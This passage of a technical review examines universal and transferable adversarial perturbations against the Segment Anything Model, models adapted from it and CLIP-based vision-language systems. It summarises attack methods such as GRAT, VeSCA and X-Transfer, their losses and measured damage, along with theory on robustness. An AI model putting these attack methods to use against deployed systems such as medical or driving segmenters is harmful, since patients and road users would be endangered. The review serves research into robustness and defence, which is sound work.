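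The linear approximation is less certain to hold at the budgets attackers use. In Croce and Hein's test on ADE20K, doubling the budget from 1/255 to 2/255 increased the damage from 0.9 to 14.8 points of mIoU. In a linear encoder, the features would move only twice as far. The extra damage could come from the mask decoder, which might tolerate small errors in the features but fail on larger ones, or from curvature in the encoder. Measuring the distance between clean and attacked features at several budgets would distinguish between these explanations.

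A more direct test would be to compute the leading singular vectors of the Jacobian of SAM's encoder for individual images and compare them across images. The Jacobian has over three trillion entries, but the method of Khrulkov and Oseledets needs only its products with vectors. Croce and Hein optimised a perturbation but did not measure singular vectors.

Measurements on SAM itself are relevant to the explanation based on dominant features. Han and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.87 between their perturbation and a photograph with the perturbation added. If two attacked photographs have only the perturbation's features in common, their similarity is about $0.87^2\approx0.76$, compared with 0.55 for clean photographs.

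Han and colleagues' loss directly rewards the similarity they measured at 0.87, so measuring it for a perturbation computed with Croce and Hein's loss would be more convincing. Han and colleagues' study is also not fully independent of the 2020 paper, because Chaoning Zhang, the first author of that paper, is one of Han's co-authors.

Attacks on SAM succeed with 100 images, and attacks on classifiers with as few as 16. These small numbers don't help to decide between the explanations, because they would be expected if any shared directions exist, curved or not. They do make it unlikely that universal perturbations work by combining the separate weak spots of many images, because attackers could then learn little about a new photograph from 100 others.

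In the DarkSAM experiments, a perturbation computed from Cityscapes did much less damage on COCO than one computed from COCO itself. If the images acted only as noise, street scenes should have worked as well as any others, so the content of the images matters on SAM, at least for DarkSAM's loss. This doesn't contradict the almost identical results that Zhang and colleagues obtained with COCO, Pascal VOC and Places365, because all three are varied collections and none is as narrow as Cityscapes. The DarkSAM result fits the explanations based on curvature and singular vectors better than a pattern whose effect is independent of the image, because directions shared among street scenes need not all be shared with indoor scenes and portraits.

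Han and colleagues' account seems closer to the earlier work by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues than they suggest when they present it as an alternative. They describe the earlier work as a search for vulnerable spots in the clean image, but a direction along which many boundaries curve is a property of the network, not of any single image. And if a pattern pushes the features of every image strongly in the same direction, the attacked features will come to look like the pattern's own. The accounts differ only if the pattern pushes the features of different images in different directions, so that each image loses its own features without acquiring common ones. The similarity of 0.87 suggests that this does not happen with Han and colleagues' perturbation.

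On classifiers, curvature and singular vectors also give largely the same directions. Jetley and colleagues stacked the DeepFool perturbations of many images, computed the singular vectors of the stack, and found nearly the same relation between directions and accuracy as they had from curvature. So three of the explanations probably describe one phenomenon as it appears at the boundary, in the hidden layers and in the final features.

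Neither of these studies of SAM measures curvature. The natural equivalent of a decision boundary is the set of images for which a pixel's mask score is exactly zero, with a separate boundary for every pixel and prompt. A simple first test would be to subtract a universal perturbation from SAM's images instead of adding it. If the perturbation works by shifting the scores linearly, subtracting it should raise the scores that adding it lowers. If it works through shared curvature, or by moving the features far from their clean values, subtracting it should do similar damage.

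*Universal Adversarial Perturbations* found that an untargeted perturbation makes classifiers assign most images to a few dominant labels, and suggested that these labels may occupy large regions of the space of possible images. SAM doesn't assign labels, but clicks on attacked images often return an almost empty mask. Background pixels normally have scores well below zero, so an empty mask might be SAM's equivalent of a dominant label, the output that requires the smallest change to most images.

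The least understood question is whether SAM relies on its vulnerable directions to segment images. To test this, one could compute a set of different universal perturbations for SAM, remove the directions they span from clean photographs, and prompt the model as usual. If the masks got much worse, SAM would resemble the classifiers that Jetley and colleagues tested, whose accuracy depends on the same directions that make them vulnerable. If the masks stayed intact, SAM would be sensitive to directions it hardly uses, and a model could in principle lose that sensitivity without segmenting worse.

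## How far a perturbation carries to other models

The explanations based on curvature, singular vectors and dominant features all concern a single network. A perturbation computed on one network works on another only if the second responds to it in a similar way. This might happen when a hospital builds its network from SAM, because the two still share most of their weights. Networks trained separately might also respond similarly, but only because their data, designs and objectives are similar.

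Papers describe a weakness as shared or common whether only adapted models inherit it or separately trained models have it too. A developer can avoid the weakness by choosing another base model in the first case, but that choice helps less in the second.

### What adaptation leaves in place

Developers who adapt SAM usually keep the image encoder with small changes and train a new mask decoder. One common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each weight matrix $W$ and adds a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. If $W$ is $768 \times 768$ and the correction has rank 4, the developer trains about 6,000 numbers instead of 590,000. Another method inserts small trainable layers, called adapters, into the frozen network.

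Let $\phi$ be SAM's encoder and $\phi'$ the adapted one. Suppose that adaptation moves the features of every image, clean or attacked, by at most a distance $a$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|\phi'(x+\delta)-\phi'(x)\|\;\ge\;\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|-2a.$$

If a perturbation shifts SAM's features by 10 units and $a$ is 2, the adapted features shift by at least 6. The new decoder was trained on the features of clean images, so a shift of that size is likely to spoil its masks too. The attacker doesn't need access to the decoder or the private training data.

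But nothing guarantees that $a$ is small for attacked images. LoRA trains few parameters, but they can be large, and the developer checks the adapted model only on ordinary images of the new task. The attacker also follows gradients, which can differ greatly between two encoders with similar features. For example, the functions $x$ and $x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differ by more than 0.01, but the first has a slope of 1 everywhere, while the slope of the second ranges from −9 to 11. An attack that follows SAM's gradients closely may therefore exploit details that the adapted model lacks.

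### Reaching a private model through public SAM

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, designed their attack, GRAT, to deal with this difference in gradients. They treat the encoder as a chain of $m$ modules. The gradient is then a product with one factor per module, and fine-tuning adds an unknown term to every factor. This follows directly from the chain rule and doesn't show how large the resulting error is, but it suggests a remedy. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the attacked and clean outputs of module $i$. GRAT maximises

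$$\Big\|\,d_m+\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\epsilon_i\,d_i\,\Big\|,$$

where the $\epsilon_i$ are random noise. Without the noise, this is the familiar distance between clean and attacked features. The random terms imitate the unknown changes from fine-tuning, so that the perturbation depends less on SAM's exact gradients.

GRAT starts from a universal perturbation computed on the largest SAM encoder with 10,000 images from ImageNet and 10,000 from SA-1B. The attacker adjusts this perturbation to each image with one step, then takes ten steps with the loss above, so the finished perturbation is image-specific.

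The team attacked three kinds of model with a perturbation budget of 10/255 and measured the results against the datasets' annotations. The medical model, which outlines organs in CT scans, adapts the smallest SAM encoder with LoRA. GRAT reduced its average Dice score from 81.88 to 5.22 per cent. MI-FGSM, a standard attack that carries over part of each step's direction to the next, reduced the score to 40.83 per cent when it maximised the plain feature distance on public SAM. The strongest of the five older attacks reduced it to about 26 per cent.

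GRAT's advantage was small on a model for camouflaged objects, because every attack worked well there. On the COD10K dataset, MI-FGSM lowered a measure of structural similarity from 0.883 to 0.372, and GRAT lowered it to 0.360. On the smaller CAMO dataset, an older attack did slightly better than GRAT.

The third model, which detects shadows, held up best. GRAT raised its balanced error rate from 1.43 to 12.46 per cent, while no older attack raised it above 5.20. This measure averages the error rates on shadow and non-shadow pixels, so an empty mask would score 50. Under GRAT alone, the model still classified most pixels correctly. Combining GRAT with PGN, one of the older attacks, raised the error to 33.98.

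The shadow and camouflage models both use adapters on the largest SAM encoder, so the method of adaptation can't explain why attacks transfer so differently to them. Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to the images and the task, since camouflaged animals appear in ordinary photographs and finding them resembles SAM's original task. MI-FGSM shifted the adapted model's features almost as far as SAM's own on these photographs, but much less on CT scans and shadow images.

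### Which of these perturbations are universal

The GRAT team did not test its universal starting pattern without image-specific steps, so the results do not show that one pattern defeats many adapted models. With ordinary MI-FGSM steps, starting from the universal pattern lowered the medical model's Dice score only from 40.83 to 37.54 per cent. The new loss without the universal start lowered it to 6.34, close to the full attack's 5.22. Ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel's change from one end of the allowed range to the other, so little of the starting pattern may survive. The pattern may also have added little because the team computed it on the largest encoder, whereas the medical model uses the smallest. It added more on the shadow model, where the error was 8.07 per cent with the new loss alone and 12.46 with the full attack.

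In *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compute a separate perturbation for each image. Their attack, VeSCA, looks for a region of harmful perturbations instead of a single point. For each image, it finds four perturbed versions that shift SAM's features a long way, as do their weighted averages. These four are the corners of a tetrahedron, or three-dimensional simplex. The attack rewards a larger volume, which pushes the corners apart. VeSCA builds four such regions and draws the final perturbed image at random from one of them. The idea is that a point inside a large harmful region is more likely to remain harmful when fine-tuning shifts the region's borders.

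VeSCA also pulls the attacked features towards the average features of 40 images from SA-1B. In tests on the shadow model, this raised the error from 6.26 to 13.23 per cent.

The table gives results for models built on SAM, again with a budget of 10/255 and scored against the datasets' annotations. Lower values mean more damage, except for shadows, where higher values do.

| Task and measure | Clean | Attack-SAM | MI-FGSM | GRAT | VeSCA |
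|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadows, balanced error (%) | 1.01 | 1.43 | 3.01 | 11.96 | 13.23 |
| Camouflage (CAMO), structural similarity | 0.847 | 0.658 | 0.372 | 0.335 | 0.316 |
| Camouflage (CHAMELEON), structural similarity | 0.896 | 0.615 | 0.342 | 0.322 | 0.317 |
| Roads in aerial images, recall (%) | 67.9 | 47.1 | 34.1 | 23.0 | 20.0 |
| Objects named in text, mean average precision (%) | 51.3 | 46.4 | 42.1 | 32.8 | 28.9 |

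VeSCA was stronger than all seven attacks in the comparison on every dataset, but its lead over the best of them was modest. The 12.7 per cent improvement reported in the paper's abstract is the largest relative gain on any dataset, not an average, and corresponds to 2.9 percentage points of recall on roads.

*Attack-SAM* did the least damage in every row of the table. It computes its perturbation through SAM's own decoder, which most of these models have replaced, while the other attacks use only the encoder. This result is consistent with the adapted models inheriting the weakness through the encoder.

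The size of the change to the encoder doesn't simply predict the damage. Qin and colleagues tested an unchanged SAM encoder, encoders with adapters and one with all its weights fine-tuned. The fully fine-tuned encoder belongs to the road model, SAM-Road, which lost about 70 per cent of its recall under VeSCA. Grounded SAM, which segments objects named in text, keeps the original encoder and lost only about 44 per cent of its average precision. Recall and average precision aren't equivalent measures, and Grounded SAM also has help from a separate detector, which finds the objects and passes boxes to SAM. The DarkSAM results suggest that a box already gives the decoder much of the information it needs.

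Better evidence for universal patterns on adapted models comes from image classification. In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023), Zhou, Hu and colleagues, the group that later built DarkSAM, studied encoders that other developers build their own classifiers on. Their attack, AdvEncoder, trains a generator network to turn one fixed input of random noise into one universal pattern. The training pushes the features of attacked images away from those of the clean images and rewards changes in fine texture.

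They tested 14 ways of pretraining an encoder, all with the same small ResNet-18 architecture, and computed the patterns on CIFAR-10. When the new classifier also used CIFAR-10, the success rate averaged 84 per cent (range 57 to 94). This is close to complete failure, since a classifier that gave every image the same label would be wrong on 90 per cent of them. But in this test the attacker used images from the classifier's own dataset, which the attack supposedly doesn't need. When the classifier used STL-10, another dataset with ten classes, the average was 53 per cent (range 30 to 72).

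Zhou and colleagues also plotted the features before and after fine-tuning. A pattern from an older method moved images just outside their class, and the fine-tuned classifier assigned many of them to the correct class again. AdvEncoder's pattern moved the attacked images into a cluster far from all the clean ones, and they remained misclassified after fine-tuning. This agrees with the inequality above, which guarantees that a shift survives adaptation only if it is large. It also fits the idea that a universal pattern imposes features of its own.

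Neither Xia and colleagues nor Qin and colleagues report a comparable test. The closest result within the SAM family is that a universal perturbation made for SAM 3 also degraded SAM 3.1's performance, but SAM 3.1 is a new release for the same task rather than a model privately adapted to another task.

### SAMs that share training data but not weights

The three sizes of SAM fall between adapted and independent models because each has its own weights, but all three were trained on SA-1B, whose masks came from earlier versions of SAM. Xia and colleagues attacked each size and tested the perturbed images on all three, using 500 SA-1B images in segment-everything mode. Each table cell gives the remaining mIoU, first under MI-FGSM and then under GRAT. The paper doesn't specify whether the reference masks are those of SA-1B or SAM's clean output.

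| Perturbation computed on | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (smallest) | 5.23 / 2.21 | 24.12 / 9.27 | 34.96 / 15.41 |
| ViT-L | 21.11 / 23.05 | 4.03 / 2.40 | 25.10 / 28.67 |
| ViT-H (largest) | 29.35 / 25.26 | 24.71 / 18.12 | 6.51 / 2.25 |

Attacks work best on the model they were computed for, but much of the damage carries over to other models. GRAT improves transfer when the attacker uses the smallest or the largest model, but makes it slightly worse with ViT-L. Its largest gain over MI-FGSM, from ViT-B to ViT-H, may be partly due to the starting pattern. If that pattern was the same as in the main tests, it came from ViT-H, so the attack already contained information about a target that was supposed to be unknown.

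Lu, Yang and Wang (2024), in *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation*, wanted owners of pictures to be able to protect them from being cut out by any promptable model. Their perturbations are image-specific, since each owner has a particular picture to protect. They compute them on the smallest SAM in two stages:

1. Warp pieces of the picture until its structure differs strongly from the original. Extra losses keep the warping smooth and the result within reach of a faint perturbation.
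2. Compute a perturbation that moves the original picture's features towards those of the warped one.

The warped picture still contains natural textures and parts of objects, but in the wrong places. They chose such a target after comparing two older feature attacks on 100 images. Pushing features away from their clean values moved them far on the source model but hardly at all on a second SAM. Pulling them towards those of another natural image moved them by similar amounts on both models. They attribute this difference to the models representing natural images in similar ways, so that a step towards another image is meaningful in both, whereas a step away from the clean features can be meaningless noise in the second. Qin and colleagues also improved their attack by pulling features towards the SA-1B average, which fits this explanation.

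Lu and colleagues tested 1,000 images with a budget of 8/255, using both clicks and boxes. The table shows the mIoU with SA-1B's automatic masks.

| Attack, computed on ViT-B | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H | FastSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Attack-SAM* with many clicks | 68.07 | 77.14 | 78.71 | 38.13 |
| Away from clean features | 63.49 | 75.12 | 77.36 | 37.67 |
| Towards another image | 61.06 | 70.70 | 72.87 | 32.64 |
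| Towards the warped picture | 51.53 | 66.07 | 68.96 | 28.83 |

The order of the attacks supports their explanation, but the absolute damage is small compared with the results of Xia and colleagues, probably in part because the attack itself is mild. It left even the model it was computed for at 51.53 per cent. When they computed it on ViT-H, it left that model at 63.31 per cent, whereas Croce and Hein reduced the same model to 7.33 per cent on ADE20K with the same budget. The images and prompts differ, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap. The low transfer scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a stronger attack would transfer.

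FastSAM has a different architecture and was trained on only 2 per cent of SA-1B. Lu and colleagues suggest that the limited data made it fragile. But they don't report its clean score, and its results under the weakest and strongest attacks in the table differ by less than ten points. Under the weakest attack, almost half of its masks already had an IoU below 10 per cent. FastSAM may miss many of SA-1B's objects even in clean images.

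The attack failed on SEEM, a segmentation model that accepts names as prompts. SEEM was trained on COCO with class labels, and Lu and colleagues think its features therefore contain information about categories that SAM's lack. SEEM's architecture also differs from SAM's, so the labels may not be the cause. Croce and Hein damaged SEEM's masks at 1/255 by attacking its own encoder, so SEEM is not robust in general, but this attack on SAM didn't exploit its weaknesses. The same could be true of SAM 2, on which DarkSAM did far less damage than on SAM.

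### Universal patterns for unseen CLIP encoders

The most thorough tests of universal perturbations across separately trained models have used CLIP, a family of encoders that match images with text. CLIP suits these tests because many organisations have trained their own versions. Developers also use CLIP encoders to process images in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures.

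*One Perturbation is Enough* (2024) presents C-PGC, which uses a generator as AdvEncoder does. Its losses push the features of attacked images away from those of the clean images and break the match between images and their descriptions. C-PGC also computes a universal perturbation for text.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, compute one image pattern against a large pool of CLIP encoders. For an image $x$ and encoders $f_1,\dots,f_k$, the attack minimises

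$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x)\big).$$

Using every encoder in the pool at every step would be slow, so X-Transfer picks a few each time, favouring those it has seldom tried and those the current perturbation fools least. With a pool of 16, picking one encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16 and took 0.3 GPU-days instead of 8. The selection rule matters less than the paper suggests, since random selection scored 66.9 per cent and the full rule 69.2 per cent.

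The team tested patterns on nine CLIP encoders outside the pool, with a budget of 12/255. An attack's success rate is the share of the clean score that it removes. For example, a success rate of 63.4 per cent would mean that accuracy falls from 70 per cent to about 26 per cent.

| Universal pattern | ImageNet | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| C-PGC, computed on a convolutional CLIP | 17.8 | 24.3 |
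| C-PGC, computed on a transformer CLIP | 40.4 | 51.6 |
| Meta-UAP, computed on ordinary classifiers | 30.9 | 50.8 |
| X-Transfer's loss, 1 encoder | 31.2 | 48.4 |
| X-Transfer, pool of 16 | 56.0 | 69.2 |
| X-Transfer, pool of 64 | 63.4 | 75.6 |

The averages look better than the ImageNet results partly because two of the eight datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, consist of tiny images that are easy to disrupt. On CIFAR-100, the strongest pattern removed 97.8 per cent of the accuracy.

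Patterns computed on convolutional encoders transferred poorly to transformers, but those computed on transformers also worked on convolutional encoders. Seven of the nine test encoders are transformers, which helps explain why C-PGC did much worse when its pattern was computed on a convolutional CLIP.

Meta-UAP's patterns did about as much damage as the best pattern from C-PGC, even though they come from ordinary image classifiers, which share neither weights nor a training objective with CLIP. So a universal perturbation can transfer without a shared base model.

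However, the test encoders are not fully independent of the pool. They have separate weights, but four of the nine were trained on image collections that were also used to train encoders in the pool. Training data also seem to influence the patterns. Huang and colleagues found that a CLIP trained on satellite images produces patterns that look like satellite images, whereas the choice of surrogate dataset made little difference.

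They then added the patterns to the input of four vision-language models whose encoders were not in the pool. For the pattern from 64 encoders, the table gives the average share of the clean score lost across two captioning and two question-answering tests.

| Vision-language model | Image encoder | Share of score removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP, ViT-G/14 | 59.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP, ViT-G/14 | 19.0 |
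| OpenFlamingo-3B | OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 42.5 |
| LLaVA-7B | OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 31.5 |

C-PGC removed 15.7 per cent on average over the same 16 tests, and X-Transfer removed 38.1 per cent. X-Transfer's weakest result was 4.0 per cent, on MiniGPT-4 with VizWiz, a collection of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. A pattern from an older method for classifiers removed more in that test.

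All these results concern attacks that only need to make the output worse. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) notes that work on pretrained encoders has mainly pursued this easier goal, and presents its attack as the first known to force a chosen output on models built from an encoder. This partly overlooks X-Transfer, which also produced universal patterns that steer vision-language models towards a description the attacker chooses.

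### Reliance on a few base models

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues argued in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) that when many systems rely on a few base models, they all inherit those models' defects. Qin and colleagues make the same argument about SAM, which they regard as a single point of failure.

Models that segment organs, shadows, camouflaged animals, roads and named objects all failed to some degree under attacks computed on SAM's public encoder. Their developers had left the encoder unchanged, adapted it with small additions or fine-tuned it completely. Keeping the adapted weights and the medical images private didn't protect the CT model. An attacker who knows its base model can develop most of the attack on a public copy.

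A shared defect does not always cause equal damage, though. BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 have the same image encoder, yet the same pattern removed three times as much of BLIP-2's score as of MiniGPT-4's. The difference could come from how each system passes image features to its language model, or from the input resolution, since the researchers had to enlarge the pattern more for MiniGPT-4. The number of systems that use an encoder is therefore an upper estimate of how many will fail badly.

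It is uncertain whether one pattern could disable many SAM-based systems at once. GRAT and VeSCA need a new computation for every image. An attacker can do this for one uploaded scan, but less easily for a live video stream. AdvEncoder shows that one pattern can still fool a model after it has been adapted for classification, and it is plausible but unproven that the same holds for models adapted from SAM.

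If patterns from ordinary classifiers damage CLIP, and patterns from one set of CLIP encoders damage others, then replacing a common base model with several separately trained ones would not remove the weakness, though it would probably reduce the damage. In the test of SAM's three sizes, MI-FGSM left 4 to 7 per cent of mIoU on the model it was computed for and 21 to 35 per cent on the others, even though all three learned from the same data. The failure to transfer to SEEM suggests that a base model with different data, labels and architecture could help more.

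It is hard to estimate how much of the risk comes from sharing a base model, because every adapted model that Xia, Qin and their colleagues attacked descends from SAM. One could test this by computing a universal perturbation on public SAM, adding it to CT scans, and running two equally accurate medical models on them, one adapted from SAM and the other trained from scratch. If only the adapted model failed, the shared base would be the cause, but if both failed, the cause would be more general, such as the way both networks learn to process images.

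## Whether broad pretraining causes the weakness

Broad pretraining could be to blame for the weakness in three senses. It could create the weakness, so that a network trained on narrow data would not have it. It could fail to remove a weakness that nearly all conventionally trained networks have. Or it could spread one weakness to many users, whatever its origin.

If broad pretraining creates the weakness, a network of the same design, trained for the same task on narrower data, should resist universal perturbations better. If broad pretraining only fails to remove the weakness, narrowly and broadly trained networks should be about equally vulnerable, and a different training objective should help even when the data stay broad. If broad pretraining spreads the weakness, one perturbation should disable many systems built on the same pretrained model, while separately built systems should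 mostly need perturbations of their own. Broad pretraining could spread the weakness whether it creates it or only fails to remove it.

### Narrow networks under attack

Broad pretraining can't be necessary for the weakness, since universal perturbations already fooled narrow classifiers and street-scene networks in 2016 and 2017. Narrow medical networks are also easy to attack, at least with perturbations made for individual images. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (2024), PGD with a budget of 8/255 lowered the Dice score of a U-Net, a standard convolutional design, from 85.52 to 21.42 per cent on three-dimensional scans. Gaussian noise lowered it only to 85.01.

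Broad pretraining could still make the weakness worse. Testing this requires comparing SAM with a task-specific segmenter under the same universal attack and budget, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The design of the attacks is one obstacle, as Zhou and colleagues note that DarkSAM and UAP-SAM2 may not suit traditional segmentation networks, whose masks have class labels. Croce and Hein's feature loss would avoid this problem, because any network with an image encoder has features to distort.

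The closest substitute for a direct test uses image-specific attacks. In *Segment-Anything Models Achieve Zero-shot Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared SAM with networks trained on Cityscapes, using 500 Cityscapes street scenes. SAM outlined the regions, SegFormer or OneFormer labelled every pixel, and each region took the most common label among its pixels. The table gives the mIoU against the annotations, with a budget of 8/255 for both attacks.

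| System | Clean | One large step (FGSM) | Ten small steps (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, larger version | 70.7 | 18.3 | 28.8 (from another study) |
| SegFormer-b0 alone | 76.5 | 35.3 | not tested |
| SegFormer-b3 alone | 81.9 | 49.8 | not tested |
| SAM with SegFormer | 73.0 | 51.6 | 21.6 |
| SAM with OneFormer | 80.0 | 59.1 | 53.5 |
| MobileSAM with SegFormer | 68.9 | 49.4 | 19.8 |
| MobileSAM with OneFormer | 75.3 | 56.3 | 49.6 |

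Yan and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that SAM's huge model and training set make it robust to adversarial attacks. Under PGD, SAM keeps 53.5 per cent with OneFormer but only 21.6 per cent with SegFormer, so the labelling network accounts for most of the difference. Yan and colleagues don't report attacking OneFormer alone, but they did test it alone on corrupted images, where one version scored higher without SAM than with it under all 19 corruptions.

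The comparison with PSPNet is no more useful. PSPNet appears to do better under PGD than under FGSM, although PGD is normally the stronger attack. The PGD score comes from another study, and a difference in the model or test settings probably explains the unexpected result.

The attacks also seem to have worked badly on the combined systems. When Yan and colleagues doubled the PGD budget to 16/255, MobileSAM with OneFormer improved from 49.6 to 52.1 per cent. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a well-optimised attack cannot get weaker as its budget grows. The combined systems take the most common label within each mask, which gives the attacker no useful gradient and may have hidden much of the weakness. Yan and colleagues suspect that the one-step attack loses its effect on SAM combined with OneFormer.

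### Large and small encoders

The SAM family offers a cleaner comparison because its encoders differ in size but share a task and most of their training data. The comparison tests encoder size rather than breadth of pretraining, but it is still relevant because developers usually train large networks when they have broad data.

DarkSAM did less damage to the mid-sized SAM than to the smallest when the prompts were clicks, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that the larger model is more robust. Their results with box prompts are mixed. The table gives the fall in mIoU, in percentage points, for patterns computed from SA-1B with box prompts.

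| Test dataset | ViT-B (smallest) | ViT-L (mid-sized) |
|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | 57.78 | 62.56 |
| COCO | 51.62 | 66.68 |
| Cityscapes | 55.41 | 51.91 |
| SA-1B | 84.22 | 52.29 |

The larger model lost more on ADE20K and COCO but less on the other two datasets. Among the small models, with click prompts and a pattern from SA-1B, MobileSAM kept at most 0.34 per cent on any of the four datasets, and the smallest standard SAM kept at most 0.91 per cent. This difference means little because both models had failed almost completely.

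The larger SAM 2 model, SAM2-S, did worse under UAP-SAM2, with an average mIoU of 37.3 per cent against 45.1 per cent for SAM2-T. These averages cover videos and still images, and patterns computed with clicks and with boxes. In the original SAM, any apparent advantage of size disappears under GRAT, a strong image-specific attack by Xia and colleagues, which left all three encoders with an mIoU of just over 2 per cent when it had access to their weights. Size therefore does not reliably make a SAM model more or less robust.

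### Broader data for classifiers

Research on image classifiers tests the effect of broader data more directly, though again mostly with image-specific attacks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) found that pretraining on larger collections of clean images did not significantly improve adversarial robustness; architecture mattered more. The most robust vision transformer classified 59.8 per cent of attacked images correctly, compared with 16.7 per cent for the most robust convolutional network. Yet two of the convolutional networks had been trained on 100 million and 940 million images, and the standard vision transformers on only 14 million.

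*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong et al., 2023) compared 55 ImageNet classifiers. Pretraining on more data clearly improved performance on natural changes such as unusual viewpoints and drawings, but its effect on adversarial robustness depended on the architecture. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a much larger version of ImageNet, made ViT and ConvNeXt more robust but made the Swin transformer less robust. If broad pretraining by itself caused the weakness, we would expect it to reduce robustness in all three architectures.

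Liu and colleagues also warn against comparing models at a single perturbation budget. Earlier studies disagreed about whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the studies' different budgets. Two models' curves of accuracy against budget can cross, so the model that is more robust at 1/255 may be less robust at 8/255.

Ordinary pretraining can help adversarial training. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) trained a ViT-B on attacked images from CIFAR-10. Starting from random weights, the network reached only about 30 per cent robustness, even on its training images. Starting from ordinary pretrained weights improved final robustness by about 20 percentage points, but a larger pretraining dataset added nothing more. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that broad pretraining causes a lasting weakness.

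### Why more ordinary images need not help

A linear model shows how a weakness can survive any number of training images. Suppose that the model computes a score $w\cdot x$ for the image $x$, and that training reduces a loss $\ell(w\cdot x)$. The gradient with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_w\,\ell(w\cdot x)=\ell'(w\cdot x)\,x.$$

Each training step therefore adds a multiple of a training image to $w$. If a pattern $\delta$ is perpendicular to every training image, so that $x\cdot\delta=0$, then no step changes $w\cdot\delta$. The model's sensitivity to the pattern stays at the value set by the random initial weights, and adding more images with the same property would not change it. Real photographs vary at least slightly in almost every direction, and broad collections probably vary in more directions than narrow ones. But the loss measures errors only on images in the collection,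 which does not include photographs with an optimised pattern added.

Even when the data do constrain the model, learning to be robust can take many more examples than learning to be accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple problem in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Each image has $d$ values and a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The image is

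$$x=y\,\theta+\sigma z,$$

where $\theta$ is an unknown vector of length $\sqrt d$ and $z$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each value. If $\sigma$ is at most a certain constant times $d^{1/4}$, one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with an error below 1 per cent. When an attacker may change each value by up to $\varepsilon$, a number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ is enough for budgets in a certain range. With noise of order $d^{1/4}$, no learning method can manage with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, up to a constant.

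The gap comes from noise in the learned weights. Let the learner average $n$ examples, each multiplied by its label, and use the result as $w$. Suppose every value of $\theta$ is +1 or −1. The correct score then averages $d$. The attacker can lower it by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, which is about $0.8\,\varepsilon\sigma d/\sqrt n$ when noise dominates the weights. The classifier survives only if this is smaller than $d$, which requires

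$$n>0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2.$$

With $\sigma$ proportional to $d^{1/4}$, the right-hand side is proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$, as in the theorem.

If an image has about 3.1 million values, as a SAM input does, and $\sigma$ is 21, a classifier learned from a single example misclassifies only about one clean image in 30,000. But an attacker with a budget of 0.25 can lower the score by more than four times its average, which defeats the classifier every time. Averaging 25 examples reduces the error on attacked images to below 1 per cent.

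In this problem, though, enough clean data will make the classifier robust without adversarial training, because the average of the examples approaches $\theta$ as their number grows. The theorem therefore can't by itself explain why SAM is so easy to attack after training on 1.1 billion masks. SAM may still have too little data for robust learning, or training on the ordinary objective may produce a fragile solution however much data there is.

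### When the most accurate answer is fragile

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a fragile solution. Each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each weak feature is Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

With $p=0.95$, the strong feature alone predicts the label with 95 per cent accuracy. With $\eta=0.03$, a single weak feature is barely better than a coin toss, but the average of 10,000 weak features has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.87 per cent of the time. Training for accuracy therefore favours the average over the strong feature.

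An attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift each weak feature's mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, which makes their average wrong 99.87 per cent of the time. The same budget can't reverse the strong feature, which is +1 or −1, so a classifier that relied on it alone would still be 95 per cent accurate.

Combining the features cleverly does not solve the problem. After the attack, the weak features of one class have exactly the distribution that the other class normally has. A classifier can recognise the true class only by trusting the strong feature over the weak ones, but on clean inputs where they disagree, the weak ones are usually right. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with clean accuracy $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is now its error rate, can have an accuracy under attack of at most

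$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For $p=0.95$ and a clean accuracy of 99 per cent, the limit is 19 per cent. More data from the same source would not change this.

In the toy model, the attacker chooses the direction of the shift to suit the label, but a universal perturbation has to use one direction for all inputs. Subtracting 0.06 from every weak feature ruins accuracy on the class $y=+1$ but makes the class $y=-1$ even easier to recognise. One direction is still enough to erase a mask. If $y=+1$ stands for an object pixel and $y=-1$ for background, the fixed shift makes the classifier label nearly all object pixels as background.

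Photographs need not behave like this example. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between images of different classes in standard datasets and found them to be more than twice the usual perturbation budgets. A classifier could therefore assign an image's class to everything within the budget around it without conflict, and so be both accurate and robust. This means the trade-off is not inevitable on such data, but it doesn't show that training on a finite set of images will find such a classifier.

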